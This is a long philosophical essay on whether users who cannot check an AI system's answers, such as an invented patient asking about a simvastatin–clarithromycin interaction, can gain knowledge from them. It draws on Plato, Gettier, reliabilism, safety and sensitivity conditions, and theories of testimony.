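# Can Human Oversight Turn AI Answers into Knowledge for People Who Cannot Check Them?

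## What does a true belief need in order to count as knowledge?

Epistemology, the study of knowledge, starts from the difference between knowing something and merely being right about it. This difference now matters in practice because many people ask AI systems questions whose answers they cannot check. One response is human oversight, in which people, or tools they run, monitor what the systems do and restrict who may use them and for what. Whether such oversight can turn a user's true belief into knowledge depends on what else knowledge requires.

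Marta, an invented user, takes simvastatin for her cholesterol. Her doctor prescribes clarithromycin, an antibiotic, and she asks an AI system whether she can take the two together. The system answers that she should not. This is correct, because clarithromycin slows the breakdown of simvastatin, which raises the risk of muscle damage. Marta believes the answer. But she has no medical training, no pharmacist to ask, and no way to tell a good answer about drugs from a bad one that sounds just as good. Does she know that she should not take the drugs together? If not, what does she lack?

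Marta's true belief may already be knowledge. Hetherington, in *Defining Knowledge*, takes a step towards what he calls knowledge-minimalism, the view that knowing may be no more than being correct in what one believes. Ordinary speech gives this view some support. In John Hawthorne's example, a teacher who asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria seems to want only a count of those who would answer "Vienna". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) reports that most philosophers who accept this weak sense of "know" also accept a stronger one, which excludes lucky guesses. If Marta had reached the same belief by tossing a coin, she would still have been right, but few people would say that she knew.

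### The tether in Plato's *Meno*

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a man who knows the road to Larissa, a town in northern Greece, can lead others there. So can a man who has never made the journey but has a correct opinion about which road it is. Meno objects that the man with knowledge will always find the way, while the man with opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates replies that the second man will always be right as long as he holds the right opinion. Meno agrees, and then wonders why anyone values knowledge more than correct opinion, or considers the two different at all.

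Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures could move. A loose statue runs away and is worth little, while a fastened one is worth a great deal. True opinions also do good while they stay, but they slip out of the mind until their owner "makes them fast with causal reasoning", in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation. They then become knowledge and last. The translation that Haslanger set for an ancient philosophy class in *Text Analysis Presentation* has "an account of the reason why", and another common rendering is "reasoning out the cause". Socrates admits that he is only conjecturing, but one of the few things he would claim to know is that knowledge differs from right opinion.

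The tether can be read in two ways. On one reading, the knower must grasp the explanation herself. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *Plato's Conception of Knowledge*, takes Plato to think that knowledge, in at least one of his senses of the word, requires explanation. A geometry lesson earlier in the dialogue also supports this reading. Socrates leads an uneducated slave to the solution of a problem by asking him questions, then says that the slave's new true beliefs need more work before they become knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* concludes that a teacher can show a pupil the answer, but the pupil has to come to understand it for himself. Marta fails this test. She would still fail it if the system told her about the liver enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, because she would be taking the explanation on trust along with the answer. A reviewer who confirmed the answer would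 not help her pass it either.

On the other reading, something must tie the belief to the fact, but the believer need not be able to say what it is. The road to Larissa fits this reading rather well, since the man who knows the road presumably knows it from having travelled it, and nobody asks him to explain why it runs where it does. The statues fit it less well, because Plato uses them to illustrate whether a belief lasts, and a person can forget a belief that was well connected to the fact. This second reading therefore owes more to modern philosophy than to the dialogue, though it may still be the better guide to knowledge. *Explanation in the Epistemology of the Meno* argues that it is more charitable to read Socrates as giving an account of understanding. If so, the two readings need not conflict. Marta does not understand the interaction, but whether she knows of it remains open. "Tether"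 can then mean whatever ties a true belief to the fact so that the belief counts as knowledge, without commitment to any one theory of what that is.

### Why good reasons are not enough

In the later *Theaetetus*, Plato has Socrates describe a jury that reaches the right verdict from hearsay about events that only an eyewitness could know. The jurors have a true belief but not knowledge. Philosophers often cite this passage as the source of the requirement that a knower have adequate support for what she believes. Twentieth-century philosophers called this support "justification". On the resulting analysis, a person knows a proposition P if and only if P is true, she believes P, and she is justified in believing P.

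Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that knowledge cannot be defined as justified true belief, and nearly all epistemologists now agree. He suggested in a footnote that Plato perhaps accepted this definition near the end of the *Meno*, but *Explanation in the Epistemology of the Meno* holds that notions of justification are out of place in reading the dialogue. Gettier's examples involve slightly laborious inferences about a job applicant and a Ford. Bertrand Russell gave an older, simpler example of the same kind.

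A woman looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two. Her belief is true, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has good grounds for her belief, since the clock has always been right and nothing about it looks wrong. Yet she does not know the time. If she had looked ten minutes later, she would have formed the same belief, and it would have been false. Marta would be in the same position if a fault made the AI system return the same warning for every pair of drugs users typed in.

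The problem is that the woman's grounds have nothing to do with the truth of her belief, so she has both only by coincidence. Gettier's readers looked for a condition that would exclude this coincidence, and the main proposals amount to rival theories of what the tether is.

### Five candidates for the tie

The most traditional candidate is the believer's own reasons. In Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a belief is justified if and only if believing is the attitude that best fits the person's evidence, and that evidence depends only on her own mental states. Philosophers call such a view internalist. The woman with the stopped clock meets this condition, so an account of knowledge that relies on it needs a further condition to rule out luck. On this view, facts about the AI system cannot improve Marta's justification unless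 they also change her evidence.

The other four candidates are externalist, meaning that the tie can exist without the believer being aware of it. The best known is reliability, the share of the beliefs produced by a process that are true, over the cases in which people use it. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it, and he later extended the idea to knowledge. In a simple version, a person knows P if and only if P is true, she believes P, and a reliable process produced her belief. Conee and Feldman, critics of the theory, count a process as reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths across a wide range of the situations people typically meet. The theory does not specify how high the proportion must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* calls this kind of reliability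 global, because it concerns the process across its many uses. The next two conditions concern local reliability, which is how the believer would have fared in situations linked to her actual one.

Robert Nozick's sensitivity condition (1981) is that a person knows P by a method M only if she would not have believed P by M had P been false (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*). In symbols this is ¬P □→ ¬B(P), where □→ means "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". To test a belief, we imagine the situation most like the actual one in which P is false, and ask whether the person still believes P there. The woman with the clock fails this test, because if it had not been two o'clock, the clock would still have read two and she would still have believed it was two o'clock.

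Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge because of what it implies about far-fetched possibilities. Suppose George can see and feel his hands. His belief that he has hands is sensitive, because he would not hold it if he had lost them. He also believes that he is not a handless victim of a demon who makes him think he has hands. This belief is insensitive, because he would still hold it if he were such a victim. A sensitivity requirement would therefore allow what Keith DeRose called an "abominable conjunction", in which George knows that he has hands but does not know that he is not the demon's handless victim.

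Ernest Sosa proposed the safety condition in 1999 to replace the failed sensitivity condition. (It is unrelated to "AI safety".) A person's belief that P is safe if, forming it as she did, she could not easily have been wrong. That is, P is true in every close possibility in which she believes it. A close possibility is one that could easily have happened and differs little from what did happen. George's belief about the demon is insensitive but safe, provided that no demon was ever a threat to him, because then no close possibility contains one. The belief about the stopped clock is unsafe because the woman could easily have looked a few minutes earlier or later and been wrong. Pritchard, in *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology*, considers a man who sees a sheep-shaped object in a field where a real sheep is hidden, and finds his true belief that there is a sheep in the field both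 unsafe and insensitive. Timothy Williamson also accepts safety, but only as something knowledge requires, not as part of its definition. Critics of the condition include Juan Comesaña, who offers a case of apparent knowledge without safety.

The last candidate is success through ability, which Sosa and John Greco have both defended. Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shot skilfully, and apt if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt, for example if one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second blows it back. Sosa holds that knowledge is apt belief, a belief whose truth manifests the believer's own competence. The woman who reads the stopped clock is good at reading clocks, but that skill does not explain why she is right.

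### The lottery, the newspaper and the fake barns

The stopped clock does little to separate the externalist conditions from one another, and philosophers have used three further cases to do that.

A woman holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets. Before hearing the result, she concludes from the odds that her ticket will lose, and it does. Many people feel strongly that she did not know it would. In another case, a man reads in a reliable newspaper that number 417,286 has won, and believes it. Most people would say that he knows which number won. But suppose the newspaper misprints one result in a hundred thousand. The man was then ten times as likely to be wrong as the woman, so the probability of being right cannot explain the difference between them.

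The third case comes from Carl Ginet, and Goldman published it in 1976. Henry is driving through a county full of barn facades, which look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn in the county and believes that it is a barn. His belief is true and he has no reason to doubt it, but most philosophers have judged that he does not know. The case is also a counterexample to an early repair to the three-part analysis, which required that a person not infer her belief from anything false. That requirement rules out knowledge for the woman with the clock, who falsely assumes that it is running, but not for Henry, who forms his belief by looking and infers nothing.

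Applied to the four cases, the five candidates give these results:

| Proposed tie | Stopped clock | Lottery ticket | Newspaper | Fake barns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer's reasons | In place | In place, if strength of evidence is all that counts | In place | In place |
| Reliability | In place, if the process is "reading a clock" | In place | In place | Depends on how one describes the process |
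| Sensitivity | Missing | Missing | In place | Depends on what would have stood there instead |
| Safety | Missing | Missing, if every close possibility counts | In place, if a misprint is a remote possibility | Missing, on most versions |
| Ability | Missing | Unclear | In place, if choosing and reading a good newspaper is ability enough | In place for Sosa, missing for some others |

The lottery case is a problem for the theories in the first two rows. The ticket holder's evidence is as strong as evidence about the future usually gets, and reasoning from such odds leads to a true belief 999,999 times in a million. A defender of either theory must add something to explain why the ticket holder does not know that her ticket will lose, or accept that she does. Sensitivity distinguishes her from the man with the newspaper. If her ticket had been the winner, she would still have believed, on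 the same odds, that it would lose. If another number had won, the newspaper would have printed that number and the man would have believed it.

Safety theorists want the same verdicts, and explain them by how far each error is from what actually happened. The ticket would have won if only a few numbered balls had fallen differently, so winning was a close possibility, however improbable. The newspaper would have printed the wrong number only if something in its procedures had failed, which they say is a larger departure from what actually happened. But Duncan Pritchard has stated the safety condition in terms of most close possibilities, and the ticket loses in most of them, which would make the woman's belief safe after all. Counting every close possibility makes her belief unsafe, but may make the man's unsafe too if misprints happen easily. McEvoy (2009), in *Safety, The Lottery Puzzle,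 and Misprinted Lottery Results*, concludes that safety does not solve the puzzle and that Pritchard's revised version does no better. Dodd (2012), in *Safety, Skepticism, and Lotteries*, argues that any version able to explain the lottery verdict also leads to scepticism, the denial of much that people ordinarily take themselves to know.

The division is different in the barn case. Safety theorists usually deny that Henry knows, because he could easily have looked at a facade and falsely believed that it was a barn. But this verdict depends on which belief they test. His belief about this particular building could perhaps not easily have been false, if nobody would have put a facade in its place. A safety theorist can reply by counting every false belief that Henry could easily have formed in the same way, including beliefs about other buildings. The sensitivity condition gives an uncertain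 verdict for a related reason, and Saul Kripke found that it also has a stranger result. Suppose that all the facades are green and all the real barns are red. Henry would then not have believed that he saw a red barn if there had been none, but he might well have believed that he saw a barn when looking at a green facade. Under the sensitivity condition, he could therefore know that there is a red barn in front of him without knowing that there is a barn.

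Philosophers who explain knowledge in terms of ability disagree about Henry. Some say that he lacks his usual skill at recognising barns when he is in that county, others that he keeps the skill but succeeds there by luck. Sosa accepts that Henry knows, and says that he seems not to because he lacks a higher state, reflective knowledge.

These disagreements apply to Marta's case. If the only support for the AI system's answer is that such answers are usually right, she resembles the ticket holder. If the system would have answered differently had the drugs been harmless together, she is closer to the man with the newspaper. If her answer is correct but she could easily have received one of many false answers and believed it just as readily, she is in Henry's position.

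### How reliable a process is depends on how one describes it

Reliability is a property of a type of process, and the process behind any belief belongs to many types. PhilPapers' *The generality problem for reliabilism* gives the example of believing that one is looking at a computer. The process that produces this belief is visual perception, but it is also visual perception under favourable conditions, and visual perception under favourable conditions at this very place and time. These types can differ in reliability, so reliabilists need to say which one determines whether the belief is justified. Henry's case shows how large the difference can be. His eyesight is excellent across all the things he looks at, but if the county has forty-nine facades and one barn, his judgment from the road that a building is a barn would be true one time in fifty.

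Marta's belief raises the same difficulty. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI system is right on 95 per cent of all questions, 85 per cent of medical questions, and 98 per cent of questions about pairs of common drugs. Her question belongs to all three groups. Using a narrower type does not settle which figure applies, because a type that includes only her belief has a reliability of either 100 per cent or zero. Every true belief, even a lucky guess, would then come from a perfectly reliable process.

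Conee and Feldman set three conditions on a solution to this generality problem. It must be principled, so that theorists cannot choose the process type case by case to get the verdict they want. The reliability of the types it selects must plausibly match how well justified the beliefs are. And it must remain true to the spirit of reliabilism, so it cannot use some other notion of good evidence to select the types. Reliabilists have offered solutions, but none has ended the dispute.

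Sensitivity and safety face the same difficulty as reliabilism. Both hold fixed the method by which a person forms a belief, so their defenders must say what counts as the same method. Safety theorists must also say which possibilities are close. Williamson concedes that we may have to decide whether someone knows something before we can decide whether her belief is safe. This is consistent with his view that knowledge is too basic to define in other terms, but it makes the safety condition less useful as an independent test in hard cases.

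No proposal has won general acceptance, according to the January 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One reason is that, as Linda Zagzebski showed in 1994, there is a way to construct a counterexample to any definition of knowledge as justified true belief plus a condition that a false belief could also meet. The method starts with a justified false belief that meets the condition, then changes the case so that the belief is true by luck. For example, Mary has good eyesight and believes that her husband is in the living room, but the man she sees there is his brother. If her husband happens to be elsewhere in the same room, her belief is true and meets every condition, but she still does not know that he is there. Such counterexamples are part of why some philosophers have given up looking for a definition.

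Whether somebody else's checking could give Marta knowledge therefore depends on which account of knowledge one accepts. Two philosophers might agree on every fact about the AI system and its overseers and still disagree about whether she knows that the drugs should not be taken together.

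## How can people learn from a source they cannot check?

Marta's position is fairly common. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* notes, most of what anyone knows about history, science, politics and other people comes from what others have said or written. Philosophers call this testimony, by which they mean any telling, in court or elsewhere, that leads one party to believe something on another's word. David Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from testimony. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most of the debate is about how and when people learn from others, not whether they can.

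A few philosophers have denied even that. One possible reason is Socrates' remark that only an eyewitness could know what Plato's jury had to decide. Longworth (2015), in *Learning from Theaetetus*, draws on Myles Burnyeat to show that under this restriction an eyewitness could never pass her knowledge on. She could not even let others know that she had it, because anyone who knew that she knew what happened could work out what happened. Longworth rejects the restriction and doubts that Plato held it. Burnyeat suggests, more narrowly, that testimony cannot pass on understanding. That would still allow Marta to learn from the AI system that the two drugs interact.

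### Reasons to trust, or trust by default

Reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker only if she has grounds independent of what the speaker has just said. According to *The Epistemology of Testimony*, this view is usually traced to Hume. Its name comes from the claim that the authority of testimony reduces to that of other sources, such as perception, memory and inference. For instance, a traveller may trust a timetable because she has seen the trains keep to it.

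Anti-reductionists think testimony can support a belief in its own right. They accuse their opponents of a form of individualism in which a person knows only what she has evaluated for herself. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains their view that people could not have the vast knowledge they get from testimony unless they belonged to a community of knowers.

The standard example of this second view is Tyler Burge's acceptance principle, which Herbert (2025) sets out in detail in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*. Burge holds that a person may accept anything intelligible that a source presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. He reasons that a source able to present intelligible claims as true is presumably rational. The hearer need not be able to explain this reasoning, or even understand it. She loses her right to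 believe only if she has a defeater, meaning information that counts against the belief or its source.

A reductionist would ask what reasons Marta has to trust the system. She may have tried it on subjects she knows well, but a good record on recipes is little evidence of reliability about drugs. She may have heard that it is good at medical questions, but that is also testimony, which she would need reasons to trust. An anti-reductionist would more readily let her accept the answer, since it is intelligible, the system presents it as true, and she has no reason to doubt it. But Burge's principle relies on intelligible speech being a sign of a rational source. A language model produces text from statistical patterns in existing writing, and that text can be fluent whether or not its source is rational. Trusting an AI system by default may therefore need a different justification.

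### Must the hearer stay alert?

Elizabeth Fricker calls views like Burge's "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She requires hearer's vigilance, which means that the hearer must herself be alert to signs that a speaker is mistaken or insincere, and would respond to them if there were any. Sanford Goldberg illustrates the worry with Polyanna, who thinks so well of people that she believes whatever they say. When an honest speaker tells her something true, she has no reason to doubt it, but she would have believed it even if she did have one. Goldberg concludes that her belief is unjustified.

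Vigilance does not have to be conscious. Peter Graham describes mental filters that respond to a speaker's track record and manner, among other things. Goldberg suggests that the mind may only need to check what it hears against what it already believes. Marta probably has filters of this kind, and they would keep her from believing the system if it contradicted itself or advised her to swallow the whole packet. But they would not catch a wrong answer about two drugs, because it would not conflict with anything she believes.

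Herbert argues that a reliabilist cannot require vigilance at all. (The "monitoring" in Herbert's title is the hearer's vigilance, not the monitoring of AI systems.) The argument has six steps:

1. Vigilance can help a hearer towards knowledge only if it tends to get things right. If her alertness led her to trust liars and doubt honest people, she would be no better off than Polyanna.
2. For a reliabilist, a tendency towards truth is all that counts. A reliabilist who requires vigilance must therefore say that beliefs formed without it would be unreliable.
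3. The reliability of a process depends on the environment. Eyesight is reliable in daylight but not in thick fog.
4. In the environment where people ordinarily talk to one another, most speakers tell the truth. Liars risk resentment, disapproval and the loss of other people's help, and many would feel ashamed even if nobody found out.
5. A hearer who simply understands and believes what people say will therefore form mostly true beliefs.
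6. Belief without vigilance is thus already reliable, and the reliabilist has no ground left for requiring vigilance.

Herbert compares the hearer to someone drawing from a jar of ninety red marbles and ten blue ones. Looking carefully at each marble would help her pick red ones, but she would pick mostly red ones even if she were blindfolded.

Experiments on lie detection give the argument some support. Participants usually watch short clips of strangers, half of whom are lying, and judge who is lying. Bond and DePaulo reviewed 384 research samples in 2006 and found accuracy within a few points of the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When Levine and colleagues set the proportion of honest statements at 25, 50 or 75 per cent, accuracy rose with it, largely because people tend to assume that others are telling the truth. Kourken Michaelian concluded that vigilance is reliable only where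 speakers are honest enough for blind trust to be reliable too.

This is too strong as a general claim. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, gives a formula for the share of a hearer's beliefs that will be true. Let *a* be the share of the source's statements that are true. Let *b* be the probability that the hearer judges a statement correctly, so that she believes it if it is true and ignores it if it is false. The share of her beliefs that are true is then

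*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

Vigilance adds very little to the accuracy of a hearer's beliefs unless she is good at spotting errors. If the source is right 60 per cent of the time and she judges correctly 90 per cent of the time, about 93 per cent of her beliefs will be true, compared with 60 per cent if she trusted the source blindly. But Michaelian's charitable estimate of people's accuracy in the experiments is 57 per cent, and at that level only about 67 per cent of her beliefs would be true. With a source that is right 90 per cent of the time, such a hearer would improve only to about 92 per cent. Marta cannot tell good answers about drugs from bad ones, so whether she believes all of them or picks among them at random, her beliefs will be true about as often as the system's answers are.

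A defender of vigilance might reply that knowledge requires the most reliable method available, not just a reliable one. Herbert answers with a case in which Katya tells Fatima that she had pasta three nights ago. Fatima would be a little safer if she also checked Katya's food diary, but she can know what Katya ate without doing so. If only the best available method gave knowledge, inventing spectacles more accurate than the human eye would stop everyone without a pair from knowing things by sight. A defender might also reply that knowledge must come from the hearer's own ability. Herbert says that understanding a speaker is already an ability, so this requirement does not show that the hearer also needs vigilance.

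Herbert says a reliabilist can accept that Polyanna knows things, as long as she lives among honest people. Anyone who finds this incredible must explain her lack of knowledge by something other than unreliability, perhaps a lack of rationality. This is a fair challenge to reliabilists, but it does not affect philosophers who already require more of a knower than a reliable method.

The fourth step is the weak point for AI systems. Herbert supports it with facts about human society, such as shame, resentment and the value of a good reputation. These may put pressure on the companies that build AI systems, but there is little reason to think they affect the systems themselves as they affect human speakers. An honest source may also be wrong about clarithromycin. If Marta can do without vigilance, something else, such as training, testing or oversight, must keep the share of true answers high.

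### Must the source itself know?

Many philosophers think of testimony as a way of passing knowledge on, which suggests that a speaker must have the knowledge first. In *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, Baggio examines this idea under the name counter-closure. According to the principle for testimony, if a hearer knows P solely on a speaker's word, then the speaker knows P. According to a parallel principle for inference, if a person knows a conclusion solely by inferring it from a premise, she knows the premise. If an AI system has no beliefs, as Baggio assumes, then it knows nothing, and by the testimony principle nobody can know anything solely on its word.

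Ted Warfield gave a well-known counterexample to the principle for inference. A man's watch reads 2:58, and he concludes that he is not late for a meeting at seven. It is actually 2:57, so his premise that it is 2:58 is false and he does not know that premise, but he surely knows that he is not late. Baggio's explanation is that the man could rely instead on the true belief that it is about 2:58.

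The best-known counterexample for testimony is Jennifer Lackey's creationist teacher, Stella, who does not believe in evolution but teaches it accurately to her pupils. Lackey argues that the pupils come to know what Stella tells them, although Stella's disbelief means she does not know it herself. Baggio adds the case of HealthBot-X, an imaginary AI system with no beliefs. Tom has had muscle weakness and pain for five years, and no doctor can find the cause. HealthBot-X suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors accept the suggestion and later confirm it. Baggio argues that Stella and HealthBot-X play the same role because both convey well-supported information that they do not believe. Anyone who thinks Stella's pupils gain knowledge should therefore accept that people can gain it from an AI system.

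Defenders of the idea that testimony passes knowledge on can fall back on a weaker principle, that only the first speaker in a chain has to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* attributes this version to Michael Dummett and Paul Faulkner, among others. Stella is then no longer a problem for them, because the biologists behind her textbooks presumably knew that what they wrote was true. Marta's answer may also meet this condition, since pharmacologists know about the interaction and the system's warning may derive from what they wrote.

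A first knower is harder to find for an answer that no human had worked out before. Baggio's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which produced structures that biologists had been unable to determine. Under the weaker principle, nobody could know such a structure from AlphaFold's prediction alone, however accurate the system was. That consequence seems to count heavily against the principle.

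The HealthBot-X case is less persuasive than Stella's. Counter-closure applies only to beliefs that rest solely on the speaker's word, and Tom's doctors had a test result. Baggio replies that the doctors gained some understanding from the AI system before the test, and would probably not have thought of the test without it. But a suggestion that leads people to look for evidence differs from a statement they accept without any. The doctors also reviewed the suggestion as experts, which Marta could not do.

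Baggio argues that the hearers in these cases gain knowledge because each speaker draws on highly reliable sources. If that is right, a source without beliefs can still give people knowledge, but only if something other than belief makes its answers reliable.

### Testimony, instrument reading or something else?

Baggio counts AI answers as testimony, but many philosophers hold that only persons can testify. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind this view. A testifier must intend to convey something, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be capable of being trusted and of betraying that trust. AI systems seem to meet none of these conditions. Goldberg observes that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program, not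 the computer. Baggio replies that we can judge a heart by how well it pumps blood without holding it responsible, and can judge an AI system's answers in the same way.

One can refuse to call something testimony and still accept that people can learn from it. Fricker calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but she does not think that a passenger who discovers that an announcement is recorded loses her basis for believing it.

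If AI answers are not testimony, they may be more like readings on a thermometer. Goldberg defines an instrument-based belief as one that a person forms by relying on an instrument's "read-out". *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) shows that treating AI answers this way demands more of the user than treating them as testimony. Ernest Sosa holds that people may trust their senses by default, but not their instruments. The instrument must be reliable, and the user needs some basis for assuming that it is, such as having seen it work repeatedly or having heard from others that it does. Keith Lehrer also requires the user to be able to answer objections to the instrument's trustworthiness. Marta could meet Sosa's condition if people who had tested the system told her it was reliable, but she could hardly answer the objections, as Lehrer requires.

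Freiman objects that theories of instruments evaluate the device and the user's eyesight, and have little to say about the content of a sentence. His alternative is a third category, which he first called technology-based belief and then developed as "AI-testimony". On his definition, a person obtains knowledge of P by AI-testimony if four conditions hold:

- the system's output states P, or she can infer P from it;
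- an AI generates the output and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved;
- she experiences the output much as she would experience a person's testimony; and
- P is true.

These four conditions are far too weak to account for knowledge, because none of them ties the belief to the fact. A faulty system that gave the same warning for every pair of drugs would meet all four whenever the warning happened to be true. It is also unclear whether an answer would still count as AI-testimony if a human reviewer had to approve it before the user saw it.

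Iizuka instead classifies beliefs by how the user treats the output. A user who takes an answer at face value regards the system as a testifier, while one who corrects it for known quirks regards it as an instrument. Someone who sets her clock ten minutes fast and sees it read 1:55 knows that it is about 1:45. Similarly, Iizuka noticed that ChatGPT often chose the wrong Japanese word for "reliabilism" and learned to replace it with the right one. On this account, an instrument doesn't have to give true readings, but it must be stable, and the user must have good reason to believe that it is stable and a reliable way of interpreting it.

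Marta cannot use the system this way, because she does not know what its errors about drugs look like. She has to take the answer at face value, so whether she forms a true belief depends on the system's reliability and her own filters. Iizuka doubts that people's filters work well on AI systems. Nobody knows whether false statements from an AI system show the same signs as false statements from people, and users who unconsciously treat the system as human may look for the wrong signs.

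The label may matter less than these demands. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) argues that new categories such as AI-testimony do little to answer the important questions, such as when people may rely on an AI system. Bell would instead model AI systems as if they were human testifiers, while keeping track of how they differ. An answer can satisfy Freiman's definition and still be a lucky guess, which supports Bell's complaint.

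### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Suppose Marta has good grounds to consider the system an authority on drugs. She must still decide how to combine its answer with whatever else she thinks. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers the view that the AI's answer should replace the user's own reasons altogether. Linda Zagzebski defended a similar view about human authorities. The argument is that if a source is right more often than the user, mixing in her own judgment will usually make her less accurate.

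Lange prefers to treat the system's verdict as one weighty reason among the user's others. Even a very good source may have overlooked something the user knows. People can also become attached to a bad authority and lose the means to question it. If the user gives up her own reasons and the system gives none for its verdict, she has none left. On Lange's account, she still defers by default, but she should withhold or reconsider her trust if the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has reasons the system plausibly did not consider.

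These rules apply only to systems that have earned default trust, and Lange thinks few current ones have. To earn it, a system would need a sustained record of accuracy, ongoing checks on its reliability, and a way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. Lange thinks some medical imaging systems come close, because they undergo rigorous clinical validation, have a narrow task, and let clinicians question odd results.

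Marta has no opinion about how the two drugs interact, so it makes almost no difference whether she replaces her own view with the verdict or weighs the two against each other. Lange grants that replacement is especially attractive for a layperson with no beliefs or reasons of her own.

Marta may, however, know something about herself that she did not type in, such as that she stopped taking simvastatin last month. She also knows that her doctor prescribed the clarithromycin. If the doctor knew about the simvastatin, the prescription suggests that a medical authority considered the combination safe. In that case, perhaps she should withhold belief under Lange's conditions, even though the system is right.

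Marta's remaining reasons would concern the system itself, such as its record on drug questions and the mistakes it tends to make. She could not learn these things from its answers, only from people who had tested or watched the system, and she would have to take their word for it.

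## Are AI answers tied closely enough to the truth without oversight?

Suppose nobody inspects the AI system's answers, and Marta has only its answer to go on when it tells her that her two drugs interact. Whether she knows that they do depends on how the system produces true answers and how easily it could have given her a false one. Oversight would have to improve on this starting point.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that people in Marta's position do not know. His argument has five steps:

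1. A person knows something only if her belief is safe, so that it could not easily have been false.
2. A source can be right with high probability and still be one that could easily go wrong.
3. Generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, is such a source. It is generally accurate, but indifferent to whether what it produces is true.
4. Its answers could therefore easily be false, even when they are true.
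5. So a person whose only basis for a belief is that generative AI produced it does not know it.

Pritchard supports the second step with the examples of the lottery ticket and a faulty parachute. The parachute opens 99 per cent of the time, but a design flaw means it comes close to failing on every jump. He thinks no sensible person would trust it, because risk depends on how close something comes to failing as well as how often it fails.

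Pritchard's third step relies on hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that AI systems present as fact, sometimes with references to works that do not exist. He attributes them to what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference". AI systems usually withdraw a false statement as soon as a user objects to it, which fits neither a confused expert, who is trying to be accurate, nor a liar, who states what he believes to be false. On Pritchard's account, such systems imitate the answers an expert would give. Most of those answers are true, so most of the imitations are too, but nothing in the process requires them to be true.

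He limits the conclusion to current generative AI and to people who simply trust the system. Developers may yet solve the problem, though he doubts that AI agents will, since they are usually extensions of the same technology. A user who watches for hallucinations and checks what she reads can still gain knowledge with the system's help, but Marta cannot check.

The fourth step is the weakest. The parachute nearly fails every time, but a system that sometimes fabricates answers did not necessarily come close to fabricating each of its true ones. It might give some answers very consistently and others by something like guesswork. We need to know how these systems go wrong to tell whether Marta's answer was fragile.

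### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, reaches a similar conclusion from image classifiers, programs that sort images into categories. A hospital trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays, using images of uninfected patients from one public collection and images of Covid patients from another. The two collections also differ in ways unrelated to the disease, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. The model learns to use these differences and does extremely well in tests on similar images.

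The example comes from a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues. They made artificial images that combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, and the model performed worse on them. Even a correct diagnosis from such a model can therefore be unsafe, because the model might have given the same diagnosis to a healthy patient positioned the same way. Researchers call a feature like the space above the shoulders a shortcut. A model that identifies gulls by the water behind them also relies on a shortcut, which works as long as the gulls are near water.

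However, a model can use an irrelevant feature and still give safe answers. Vandenburgh imagines a model that must report whether *x* is 0 or 1, and is also given an irrelevant number *y*, also 0 or 1. It calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and reports 1 if *z* is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The irrelevant number can affect *z*, but the report is always correct because *z* is 0 when *x* is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when *x* is 1. Safety depends on whether the irrelevant feature could change the answer.

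Whether an AI system gives doctors knowledge can also depend on where they use it. Suppose a Covid detector mistakes SARS for Covid. Where SARS is rare, the detector may be both reliable and safe. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS and been misdiagnosed. That hospital is like Henry's county of barn facades.

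In *AI as a pathway to knowledge?*, a talk at the University of California, Irvine, Nikolaj Pedersen (2025) also argued that a true belief formed by a reliable AI method may still fall short of knowledge. He would add a condition that keeps highly inaccurate inputs out of the method. In a second talk, listed in the programme of UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), he argued that many true beliefs based on AI are unsafe. Part of his evidence came from adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier gets badly wrong after changes too small for people to see.

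Vandenburgh gives such examples less weight. People can be fooled too, for instance by mules disguised as zebras, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know they are seeing zebras. Deception undermines knowledge only where it is likely enough. If Vandenburgh is right, adversarial examples pose little threat to Marta unless someone is tampering with what she sends to the system.

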